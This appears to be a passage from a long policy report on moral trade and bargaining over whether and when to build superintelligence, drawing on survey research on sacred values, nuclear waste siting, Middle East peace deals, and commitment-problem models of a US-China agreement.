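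A deal over superintelligence would last a long time, and the parties would be strangers or rivals. A company might sell a five-year delay when it would have needed five more years anyway. An objector might accept payment to end a campaign that was about to fail. Inspectors can count a company's chips, but they can't observe what it would have done without the deal. Ord also warns that people may take up a harmful practice in the hope of being paid to stop. In the same way, a state might speed up its AI programme to raise the price it could charge for slowing down.

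Strangers have made some moral trades. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was certain. Each voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained a vote where it could matter and Nader lost none nationally. These voters had to trust each other only until election day. Repledge, a site built for the 2012 election, was meant to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it never completed a trade.

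### Moral tastes and ordinary tastes

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc contrasts moral trade with ordinary trade. Someone who likes raspberries can be glad that other people prefer blueberries, because that leaves more raspberries and gives them someone to swap with. But someone who thinks eating meat is wrong would rather everyone agreed. Pelc therefore thinks moral trade can only narrow a gap that both sides wish did not exist.

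By this test, a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so each can keep their own holy days are not making a moral trade, because neither minds how the other worships. Ord's definition is wider and would probably include the swap. The distinction separates two kinds of objector who want human life to stay much as it is. One wants to live that way personally, among like-minded people, and might be satisfied with a place to do so. The other thinks it wrong for anyone to remake humanity, and would be at most partly satisfied by such a place.

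Pelc also models a Democrat and a Republican who each have $100 for their party but could give it to public parks instead. Each person's payoff is γ times how much more their own party receives than the rival party, plus α times the amount that goes to parks. γ measures how partisan the person is, and α how much they value parks. Suppose γ is 2 and α is 0.5 for both. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel out and each gets 0. If both give to parks, each gets 100. But if one promises to give to parks and secretly gives to the party, the cheat gets 250 and the other person gets −150.

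Pelc expects committed partisans to find the deal less attractive, but the formula doesn't quite show this. As long as equal donations cancel out, the deal is worth 200α to each person, however partisan they are. Stronger partisanship (a higher γ) instead raises the reward for cheating and the loss from being cheated. If the same holds for superintelligence, passionate builders and objectors would gain as much from a truce as lukewarm ones but would need far better enforcement.

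The model also needs a cause, such as parks, that both sides value. Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such causes scarcer, because opinions on more subjects line up with party loyalty. Safety research and medical AI are plausible common causes for builders and objectors now. They would no longer be if attitudes to AI split along party lines and each side came to see the other's favourite research as a trick.

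Pelc put deals like this to about 4,300 Americans in two surveys before the 2024 election. In the first, 86 per cent said they would redirect a party donation to a charity if an opponent did the same, and 73 per cent said the same of a donation to a pro-choice or pro-life group. The second survey ran in the last days of the campaign and offered Democrats and Republicans a deal to fund public parks. Even then, 83 per cent accepted, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderate ones. A quarter of the people in the first survey said their main worry was that the other person would not keep the deal, more than chose any other worry on the list.

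These answers are encouraging, but the $100 was imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing. Some had first read a short account of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade, perhaps because it reminded them that they were bargaining over a sacred value. The surveys also leave open whether trading makes opponents like each other more. The early draft reports no significant effect, but the summary of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, points to evidence that trading may increase political tolerance.

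### Dividing space, time and resources

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people with unusual values may be able to get nearly everything they want, as long as other people don't much want the same things. Their example is a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could buy most of them while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

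Their largest example is a division of the universe. They suppose that most people would be happy with a future of peace, health and plenty. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible to exist. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy that humanity can reach. In Tomasik's dispute over wild animals, an even fight was worth 50 points to each side and the compromise was worth 60. This division would be worth nearly 100 to each side, because the Milky Way is enough for nearly everything the majority wants, which leaves billions of galaxies for the minority.

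People can also trade when they differ about timing. Some want benefits soon, for those now alive, while others don't mind when the benefits arrive, so the patient can let the impatient go first in return for more later. Groups may also want different resources. One may need rocky planets to live on, while another may want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Different attitudes to risk also make trades possible. A cautious group could leave the most distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled, to a group more willing to take risks.

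Two groups can sometimes use the same resources to get what each values. Suppose one believes that only bliss matters and the other cares mainly about wisdom. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the groups could build a *hybrid good*, a single society of beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group controls half of all resources, the hybrid is worth building only if each considers it more than half as good as the society it would have built alone with everything. Suppose, for illustration, that each group would get 100 points from using all the resources and 50 from using its own half. A hybrid that is 90 per cent as good by each group's standard would give both 90 points, but if it is only 40 per cent as good, both should keep their halves.

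All these gains shrink when both sides value resources in proportion to quantity. The majority in the Milky Way example loses little by giving up the other galaxies because it has little use for a second one. A group that values its thousandth galaxy as much as its first has no such easy concession to make, since every galaxy it gives up is an equal loss. If another such group wants something quite different done with each galaxy, and no hybrid of the two uses is worth much to either group, they have no more to gain from trade than Tomasik's makers of paperclips and staples.

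People with closely related moral views can find it hardest to trade with each other. Two believers who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, want the same resources for incompatible uses. Either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that as people get richer, preferences for ever more of something will become more common, because these are the desires left once someone has everything they want for themselves. Such desires may not be noble. In his summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives the example of people collecting galaxies like stamps. Billionaires' giving also offers little support for the hope that wealth makes people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about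 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn.

The terms of a bargain therefore depend on when it is made. People who still lack ordinary good things might trade away distant galaxies for them today, but would demand much more after superintelligence had made them rich. This gives someone who wants most of the universe a reason to settle early. Sellers should be wary of early deals for the same reason, given how many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers for almost nothing.

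Forethought also warns that a majority vote can destroy these gains, because voters may ban something that they barely care about but a minority values above all else. If a vote only decided which of two groups got every galaxy, it would exclude a division that gives both groups nearly everything they want. Bargaining would make that division easier to reach, but it also lets one group threaten to create what another hates. MacAskill thinks compromise is the most likely route to a near-best future, but his best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be.

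### Humans and digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the same reasoning to humans and conscious software. Such minds might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, for example because they cost less to run and live through more experience in each hour. A total utilitarian would then want all resources to go to digital minds, but most humans would strongly prefer to keep those resources for themselves.

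Shulman and Bostrom propose giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, a 0.01 per cent share would equal everything the world produces today, and they expect growth well beyond that.

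Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to stop either side from trampling the other later than to agree on the percentages, especially once digital minds greatly outnumber humans and, under ordinary democratic principles, could vote to change the property laws. The 90 per cent figure also depends on humans caring mainly about what they have. Someone who wants humanity to remain in charge, as Altman and Brockman say they do, might see almost no value in this arrangement.

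### Trades over the decision to build

Most of these proposals concern a world that already has superintelligence. The table applies them to the earlier question of whether to build it.

| Trade | What the builder gives up | What the objector gives up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in exchange for faster medical use of narrow AI | Years of profit and perhaps the chance to be first | Limits on much of today's AI | Illustration, built from published arguments |
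| An Earth kept largely as it is in exchange for freedom elsewhere | Most uses of Earth | Any say over the rest of space | In the literature for a world with superintelligence, an illustration as a price for building it |
| A small guaranteed share for humans | 0.01 per cent of resources | Human control of nearly everything else | The same |
| Both sides stop funding rival campaigns | Its lobbying for permission to build | Its lobbying for a ban | Illustration, modelled on the gun-control example |

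The medical trade is between people who count only those now alive and people who also count future generations. The second group can accept a long delay to superintelligence, because if humanity could last a billion years, a delay of 50 years would take up only one part in 20 million of that time. They could therefore offer the first group better medicine, developed without superintelligence, in exchange for agreeing to wait.

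Parts of this idea have already been published. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion article, proposes limiting a deal to superintelligence and letting countries race to build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. Its examples are drug discovery and drone warfare, though many objectors would be less willing to concede the second. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay in favour of slowing down, counts the delay in benefits to people alive today as a real drawback of restraint. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that effective anti-ageing treatments would make a much later launch best for people now alive.

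Under Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, a lower death rate justifies a longer delay. If launching today carries a 50 per cent risk, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If medicine halved the death rate at once, the best delay would rise to about 15 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 10 per cent. If medicine cut deaths by nine-tenths, the best delay would be about 32 years and the risk under 2 per cent. An objector who wants delay for safety therefore has a selfish reason to pay for research into ageing.

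Bostrom doubts that narrow AI will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Fewer deaths also lengthen the best pause less in his more detailed model, where people care somewhat less about later years and most safety progress comes soon after the first AGI-capable system exists. Even if deaths fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause in that model would be only moderately longer.

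Ord's question about what would have happened anyway also applies to the medical trade. Companies already build medical AI and expect to profit from it, so a promise to allow more of it may be worth little to the builder. Objectors would have to add something new, such as public money for trials or faster approval of treatments. They would also need a way to tell narrow AI from more general AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A wide exemption for medicine would make that harder, because a company could present general-purpose research as drug discovery.

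A trade over Earth and space is further from anything a government could sign. In MacAskill's version, environmentalists control the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies, and both groups get most of what they want because neither much values the other's share. This could be a very good deal for an objector who wants a traditional life and has no wish to impose it on others. But the first superintelligence would almost certainly be built on Earth, by companies whose staff, customers and power supplies are all here. The objector would have to accept this before receiving the protected planet. Forethought hopes superintelligence will make unbreakable contracts possible, but no such contract would exist when the objector had to decide.

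Ord points out that moral trade guarantees an improvement only according to the views of the people who make it, so a deal that pleases both parties can still look terrible to someone else. For example, a deal to keep Earth as it is would let wild animals go on suffering, which Tomasik's animal welfarists would regard as a disaster.

### A share of space for someone who expects extinction

Dividing the galaxies works because what the utilitarians do in theirs doesn't affect the Milky Way. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would endanger everyone would reject that premise. On their view, a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten people on the protected Earth as much as anyone else, and the promise of a planet or a galaxy would be worthless to them if it killed them.

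Suppose an objector values life without superintelligence at 50, a generous share of a successful future at 100 and extinction at 0, and puts the chance of extinction after a launch at 90 per cent. A promise of that share is then worth 10. Assume also that refusing the promise leads to either extinction or life without superintelligence. The objector should then refuse and keep campaigning if the campaign has more than a 20 per cent chance of preventing the launch. At a 99 per cent risk of extinction, the promise is worth 1, and campaigning is better if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of success. The promise is worth nothing to an objector who is certain of extinction, however large the share.

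Such objectors may still be open to a trade over timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a worldwide ban with no end date, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. A builder could offer people like them a longer wait or stricter proof of safety. Either might raise their estimate of the chance of survival, which an offer of more galaxies would not do.

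## Objectors who refuse to be paid

People who expect extinction may still be willing to bargain over when superintelligence is built. Other objectors refuse money on any terms, and some grow more hostile when offered more. If many opponents of superintelligence react this way, a builder who opens talks by offering money could make a deal harder to reach.

### Nuclear waste

The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a village that might host a radioactive waste site whether they would accept it, then asked the same people to imagine that parliament had decided to compensate every resident. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent among 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another survey of 206.

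The size of the offer made almost no difference. The first offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. When interviewers raised them, in some cases to $8,700, only one person who had refused then accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this as *crowding out*. Some residents had accepted the site as a civic duty, because the waste had to go somewhere. Once they were offered money, they weighed it against the risk, and many decided it wasn't enough. The questions were hypothetical, though, and some people may have refused the second time to show an interviewer that they couldn't be bought.

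The explanation only partly fits superintelligence. The Swiss waste already existed, so some community had to take it, whereas nobody has to build superintelligence. Few people would accept a risk of death from it as a civic duty, so offering money would crowd out less goodwill.

Payment has had mixed results elsewhere. *Public attitudes toward siting a high-level nuclear waste repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans in which annual compensation did not significantly reduce opposition. Residents' attitudes depended more on how seriously they took the risk to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. But Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in a randomised choice experiment that economic incentives reduced free-riding by people who want nuclear power but not the waste.

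In South Korea, a deal that included money did win consent. Local protests had blocked one proposed nuclear waste site after another for almost two decades. In 2005 the government offered the host community 300 billion won, then about $300 million, and promised that the community would never have to take spent reactor fuel. Four places held referendums on the same day, and the city of Gyeongju won with almost 90 per cent in favour. The money probably helped, but the promise also limited the danger, and the referendums let voters refuse.

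People also care how the authorities choose a site. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, found that people accept a lottery only if every site in the draw is an efficient choice. Superintelligence would endanger every community at once, so neither a lottery nor a contest between volunteers would work for it.

### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock traces reactions like these to *sacred values*, which people refuse to exchange for money or other material goods. These values need not be religious. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) gives racial equality and individual freedom as examples alongside faith in God.

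People make *routine* trade-offs, such as paying money for a house, without embarrassment. A *taboo* trade-off sets money against something sacred, such as a child's life. A *tragic* trade-off sets two sacred things against each other, as when a hospital has one liver for two dying children. Taboo trade-offs cause outrage because "to compare is to destroy", as Tetlock and colleagues put it. Someone who would put a price on a friendship or a child seems unfit to be a friend or a parent.

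To test this, they told 228 people about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In some versions, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In others, saving Johnny meant letting another boy die. Participants then rated the director's decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

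| Director's decision | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult one |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny and gives up the $1 million | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Keeps the $1 million for the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saves Johnny and not the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Saves the other boy and not Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People thought better of a director who agonised over which of two boys to save, but worse of one who hesitated between saving a boy and saving money, even if he chose the boy. A government that spent months haggling over the price of its citizens' safety might therefore anger them even if it refused the money. Politicians who privately wanted a deal would have reason to reject the first offer at once.

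In a separate experiment with student activists, markets in organs, votes and adoption rights outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the 12 libertarians. Builders who think like those libertarians may not realise that a generous offer could offend other people.

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often stop objecting to a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. An offer of $100,000 for accepting a 1 per cent risk of death is plainly taboo. But people can weigh the 60 million deaths in each year of waiting against the danger to billions from an early launch without shame, because that choice is tragic. The builder would also have to be sincere, since an objector who found that the concern for the dying was a cover for profit would have good reason to be angrier than before.

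Researchers disagree about how firmly people hold sacred values when refusing to compromise means giving up a lot. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values (2017)* argues that deference to these values must weaken as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. Hospitals, for example, limit what they spend to save a life. If that is right, some people who say no compensation could make superintelligence acceptable would bargain once refusal meant giving up a cure for their own child.

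### Offers to Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether sacred values hold up in a real dispute. It surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question, and some ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. These *moral absolutists*, as the paper calls them, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around four in five of the refugees.

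Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a peace deal. In the basic version shown to some settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and Gaza. The second version added an incentive, which for these settlers was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead added a symbolic concession by the other side.

When offered the incentive, people who opposed compromise without being absolutists became less angry and less supportive of violence, as an economist would expect, while absolutists became more so. Even a promise of prosperity, free from war and terrorism, backfired among absolutist settlers.

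Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel in one respect, because it concerns a technology rather than ancient land. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports a pilot survey of 75 Iranians, in which adding $40 billion to a deal made people who held the programme sacred predict more public anger. Only eight participants held it sacred, so the evidence is weak.

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) then surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. About 1,400 of them considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others threatened more sanctions if it refused. The analysis combined these two kinds of offer. Fourteen per cent of this group said Iran should not stop, however great the benefits. Among them, the added terms lowered approval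 of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Everyone else gave much the same answers with or without the added terms.

The fall in approval was barely statistically significant, and only in a one-sided test. The researchers found no backfire in a parallel experiment on nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely with sovereignty and religion. But the weapons experiment included only 75 people with a sacred value, and the difference between the two experiments was not significant.

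Much of the evidence for the backfire effect comes from one team. Scott Atran, who worked on both the Middle Eastern and the Iranian studies, describes similar research with Indonesians, Indians and Afghans in a summary published by Library of Social Science (2016). Replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence. The participants were also asked about hypothetical deals, so none of them turned down real money.

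Iranians had come to treat nuclear energy as sacred within a few years, while their government compared the dispute over it to the struggle to nationalise oil half a century earlier. The issue of superintelligence could become sacred as quickly, both to the people building it and to those who oppose it. If Americans or Chinese came to see building it as their national destiny, a foreign offer to pay them for restraint could backfire, just as an offer to pay an objector could.

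### Concessions that softened opposition

In the third version of the peace deals, the other side gave up something it held sacred. Israel might apologise for the wrongs done to the Palestinians, or Palestinians might recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land. These concessions did not change the practical terms of the deal. In one deal, for example, Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, but the terms already said that Israel would take no refugees.

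Among absolutists, a symbolic concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust in Palestinian students by about half compared with the basic deal, and the odds of intense support for violence in settlers by three-quarters. It reduced the worst hostility without turning opponents into supporters. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so the gesture seems to have mattered for its own sake.

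Interviews with leaders suggest that they may require a gesture from the other side before negotiating. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers in 2006 that talks about the right of return could follow if Israel would "apologize for our tragedy in 1948". Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Israel felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

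For superintelligence, the nearest equivalent to an apology would be for developers to admit that they had no right to expose everyone to danger without asking. Objectors could acknowledge that some people whom the technology might have saved will die during the wait. Each admission would concede a point that the other side cares about, without any payment. Lawyers might resist the developers' admission because plaintiffs could use it in court, but that risk might also make it more believable.

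A shared sacrifice would have to involve more than shared danger, because objectors already know that an AI catastrophe would kill the builders too. A government that prides itself on technological leadership could formally renounce any claim to be first, and objectors could give up their demand for a permanent ban in return. The Middle Eastern experiments support this kind of exchange only indirectly, because the concessions in them involved no material loss, while renouncing the race would be a material concession as well as a symbolic one.

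A veto also gives the objector power, which is much more than recognition. Ginges and colleagues didn't test a veto, but Gyeongju's referendum and the research in Nevada suggest that control matters to people who live with a risk. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend strict federal standards and local control over how a repository operates.

### What opponents of AI tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", defined much as this report defines superintelligence. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Sixteen per cent wanted development to proceed through normal business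 or as fast as possible. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and respondents read about "extreme risks" as well as enormous benefits before answering.

The people who said "never" could have chosen an option that made safety the condition. Some may object to superintelligence even if it is safe, while others may doubt that anyone could prove it safe. A negotiator would need to know how many people are in each group.

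Proof of safety could reduce opposition far more than money. If it satisfied everyone who asked for it, only the 30 per cent in the "never" camp would still be firmly opposed. If an offer of money so offended half of the conditional group that they joined that camp, the camp would grow to 47 per cent. Gallup also found that 80 per cent of American adults would keep safety and data security rules for AI in general, even if AI developed more slowly.

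Research suggests that many opponents of present-day AI have moral reasons. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved beneficial. The study covered uses such as art, legal tools and companionship. According to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI was also a more moralised subject than vaccines or genetically modified food in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024.

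These attitudes also predicted behaviour. A later version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that when some of the same people went on to do a task in which AI could help, a one-standard-deviation increase in moral opposition was associated with 42 per cent less AI use. Yet people with moral objections usually explained them in practical terms. A builder who met every practical demand might therefore find the objector still opposed.

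Other opponents do drop their objections when the technology performs better. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about automation in 940 occupations. People accepted it in about 30 per cent of occupations today and would accept it in 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than a human, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. However, accepting a machine in somebody's job is very different from accepting a risk of extinction.

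None of these surveys asked whether people would accept superintelligence in return for compensation, so the evidence on payment comes from analogies. The waste sites are the better guide to how people respond to money for a physical risk, and the Middle Eastern and Iranian studies are the better guide to how they respond when identity is at stake. Neither can show how many people would refuse payment for superintelligence, but they give a builder good reason to find out what an objector considers sacred before offering money.

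### Reasons for refusing any price

Some people believe that God gave humans a unique place in creation and that nobody should make a mind that surpasses them. Faith leaders signed the October 2025 Statement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. A treaty could recognise this belief by denying AI legal personhood and reserving decisions such as criminal sentences for humans. Many people without religious objections might welcome that too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 81 per cent of Americans would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if the AI were proven more accurate.

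Such guarantees could satisfy a believer who worries about how people will live alongside superintelligence, but not one who thinks making it is a sin. Religious communities sometimes reinterpret their own teachings, and Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* presents reframing as a way past such barriers. But a believer is unlikely to accept a new reading of scripture from an AI company.

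An objector may instead claim a right not to be endangered without consent. They might accept payment after agreeing to the risk, but not in place of agreement. A veto would answer the objection directly, and an apology for past risks could help if the builder also stopped imposing new ones. But so many people hold this right that they are unlikely to all consent. Even if only about 200 governments had a veto, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of consenting, the chance that all would consent would be about 13 per cent. Citizens whose governments consented could still object that nobody had asked them. Reducing the risk to an everyday level would help more, if the parties could agree on what that level is.

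Loyalty to future generations is easier to accommodate. A parent who refuses to sell a grandchild's safety may feel like a trustee with no authority to trade it away. Paying people alive today strengthens this objection, because they would collect the money while their descendants bore much of the loss. A longer delay and stricter proof of safety would protect those descendants directly. The treaty could also appoint a guardian for future people with power to block a launch, but the guardian would have to guess what those people would want, and some might wish their ancestors had built superintelligence sooner.

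Lastly, an objector may suspect a bribe. If a company offers a fortune for a signature, people may conclude that the danger is worse than the company admits, or that it is buying their leaders. The company could reduce some of this suspicion by publishing its safety evidence, letting independent experts check it and making every payment public. That might still not be enough for people who hold the issue sacred. Dehghani and colleagues asked Iranians whether they thought the deals were misleading, and found that suspicion did not explain the backfire.

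The timing of an offer may also matter. In Switzerland, where offers of money had once halved support, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* found that 71 per cent of people favoured rewarding the region that hosts a repository, as long as the reward was not excessive. Voters might similarly accept a share of the gains from superintelligence as fair if they had already approved its safety conditions and the share was not a reward for their votes. Governments would still have to settle the shares before the launch. They could also promise everyone the same sum whichever way the vote went, which would look much less like a bribe but would give nobody a financial reason to vote yes.

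## Whether the parties would keep the bargain

If governments agree before a launch how to share the gains, each share is worth something only if the builder still pays it afterwards. When one party stands to gain later by breaking a bargain, the others may refuse to sign it, even though everyone would do better by signing and keeping it. This *commitment problem* can prevent a deal even when the parties agree on the facts, understand each other's aims and have found terms that suit everyone.

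### When power shifts after the signing

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both lived in peace than fought a duel. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. People who deal with each other repeatedly often stay honest because a victim of cheating can retaliate next time, but here the victim would be dead.

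A slower version of the problem arises when one state is growing stronger. Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, for example, Austria and Germany worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worth little because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger.

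*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how far power can shift before a bargain fails. Suppose a builder and an objector are two states with 100 units to divide, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. The builder has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight now and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. By fighting now, the objector can expect 70 per cent of the remaining 80 units, or 56. Next year the builder could expect 72 from a fight, so it won't settle for less, and the most it can credibly promise the objector is 28. The objector therefore does better to fight now, although both would prefer any lasting division that gave the objector between 56 and 76.

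Powell's rule is that bargaining fails if the increase in what one party could win by fighting is larger than the surplus. Here, what the builder could win by fighting rises by 48 units, from 24 to 72, and the surplus is only the 20 units that a fight would destroy. With a loss of that size, a deal can hold if the builder's chance of winning rises by up to 25 percentage points. It can hold after a larger rise if the builder hands over enough before its power grows.

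### Superintelligence as a hard case

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a country that builds superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, nobody could then hold that country to its earlier treaties. In Powell's terms, it could take all 100 units with almost no losses, so no promise it made beforehand would be credible.

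This changes the earlier example, in which a builder with a 30 per cent chance of winning paid the objector 25 to agree to conditional development. If the payment is due after the launch, the objector should count it as zero. The deal is then worth 70 to the objector, the same as the fallback. If the builder might also drop the safety conditions once it is strong enough, the deal is worth less than the fallback, and the objector should refuse.

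Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less sure that such an advantage is possible, because its owner would have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory attack to a tolerable level. They also point out that rivals won't be certain what the United States can do or wants to do. A rival who thinks American dominance is unlikely, or would be brief, needs less reassurance not to attack first.

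Even so, they find most ordinary reassurances weak. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments would have lost much of their power to retaliate. An expensive gesture of goodwill wouldn't prove much either, because a government that planned to dominate everyone would have at least as much reason to make it. That government too would want to avoid an attack while it was still building superintelligence. Even a sincere promise may fail because leaders are replaced, or because they want different things once they have the power to take them.

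### A deal between the United States and China

Forethought's essay on early agreements includes a model of what the two leading countries could gain from a deal that both kept. Each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them wins a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both governments have logarithmic utility, meaning that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

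On that scale, 10,000 units are four steps above 1 unit. An even chance of winning is worth two steps, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If the two countries agreed to split the 10,000 equally, each would get 5,000, which is 50 times that guaranteed amount. The table shows the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept in place of the gamble, and the surplus left for them to divide.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
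|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both countries would prefer an even split to the gamble as long as the American chance of winning lay between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range they could still agree, but only on an unequal split. They could also reach a deal even if both were very overconfident. If each believed it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would still accept about 4,000 units, and there would be enough for both.

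These results depend heavily on the governments' caution. If they valued every unit equally, a 50% chance of 10,000 units would be worth as much to them as a guaranteed 5,000, and a deal would save them only what they would have spent or lost in the race.

### Why waiting costs agreement

The surplus shrinks as one country becomes more likely to win, because the leader has less to fear from the gamble and demands more to give it up. Even if the countries do not know which way the odds will move, they should expect to lose by waiting. Suppose the American chance is 80 per cent, and news next year is equally likely to raise it to 95 per cent or lower it to 65. The surplus would then be either 3,688 or 9,577, an average of about 6,630, compared with 8,409 today.

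The leader may want to wait anyway. If the countries always split the surplus equally, the United States would get about 5,800 units by signing now, but it would value the gamble of waiting at about 6,500. China would get about 4,200 now and would value waiting at only about 3,000. China could therefore offer the United States 6,750 units to sign now and keep 3,250, and both would do better than if they waited. Forethought concludes that the weaker side can always offer the leader enough to sign early, provided that both sides agree about the odds and expect the deal to hold.

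That second condition is harder to meet early, when nobody has tested ways to enforce such a deal. Once one side has won, it could take the other's 5,000 units. But in the model, doubling its resources would only raise the winner from 3.7 steps to 4. If breaking the agreement carried more than about an 8 per cent chance of leaving the winner with 1 unit, it would do better to keep it. Enforcement can therefore deter governments this cautious without being certain to work, as long as it remains a real threat after one side pulls ahead.

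### Growing in step

The two countries could preserve that threat by growing at the same rate. In Forethought's version, each watches the other and retaliates against small violations before they become large ones. This can work if each can see how strong the other is, no single violation could be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Some theory supports moving in small steps. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. As long as power shifts smoothly, the weaker state cedes territory little by little and the two never fight. They go to war only when one concession makes the other side suddenly much stronger, as ceding a mountain pass might. AI may not advance smoothly, though, particularly once AI systems do most of the research on their successors.

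The countries could also deliberately leave themselves open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could strike without risking destruction, and Plan A's threat to destroy data centres has the same purpose. But Forethought worries that a country could secretly build up the means to break away.

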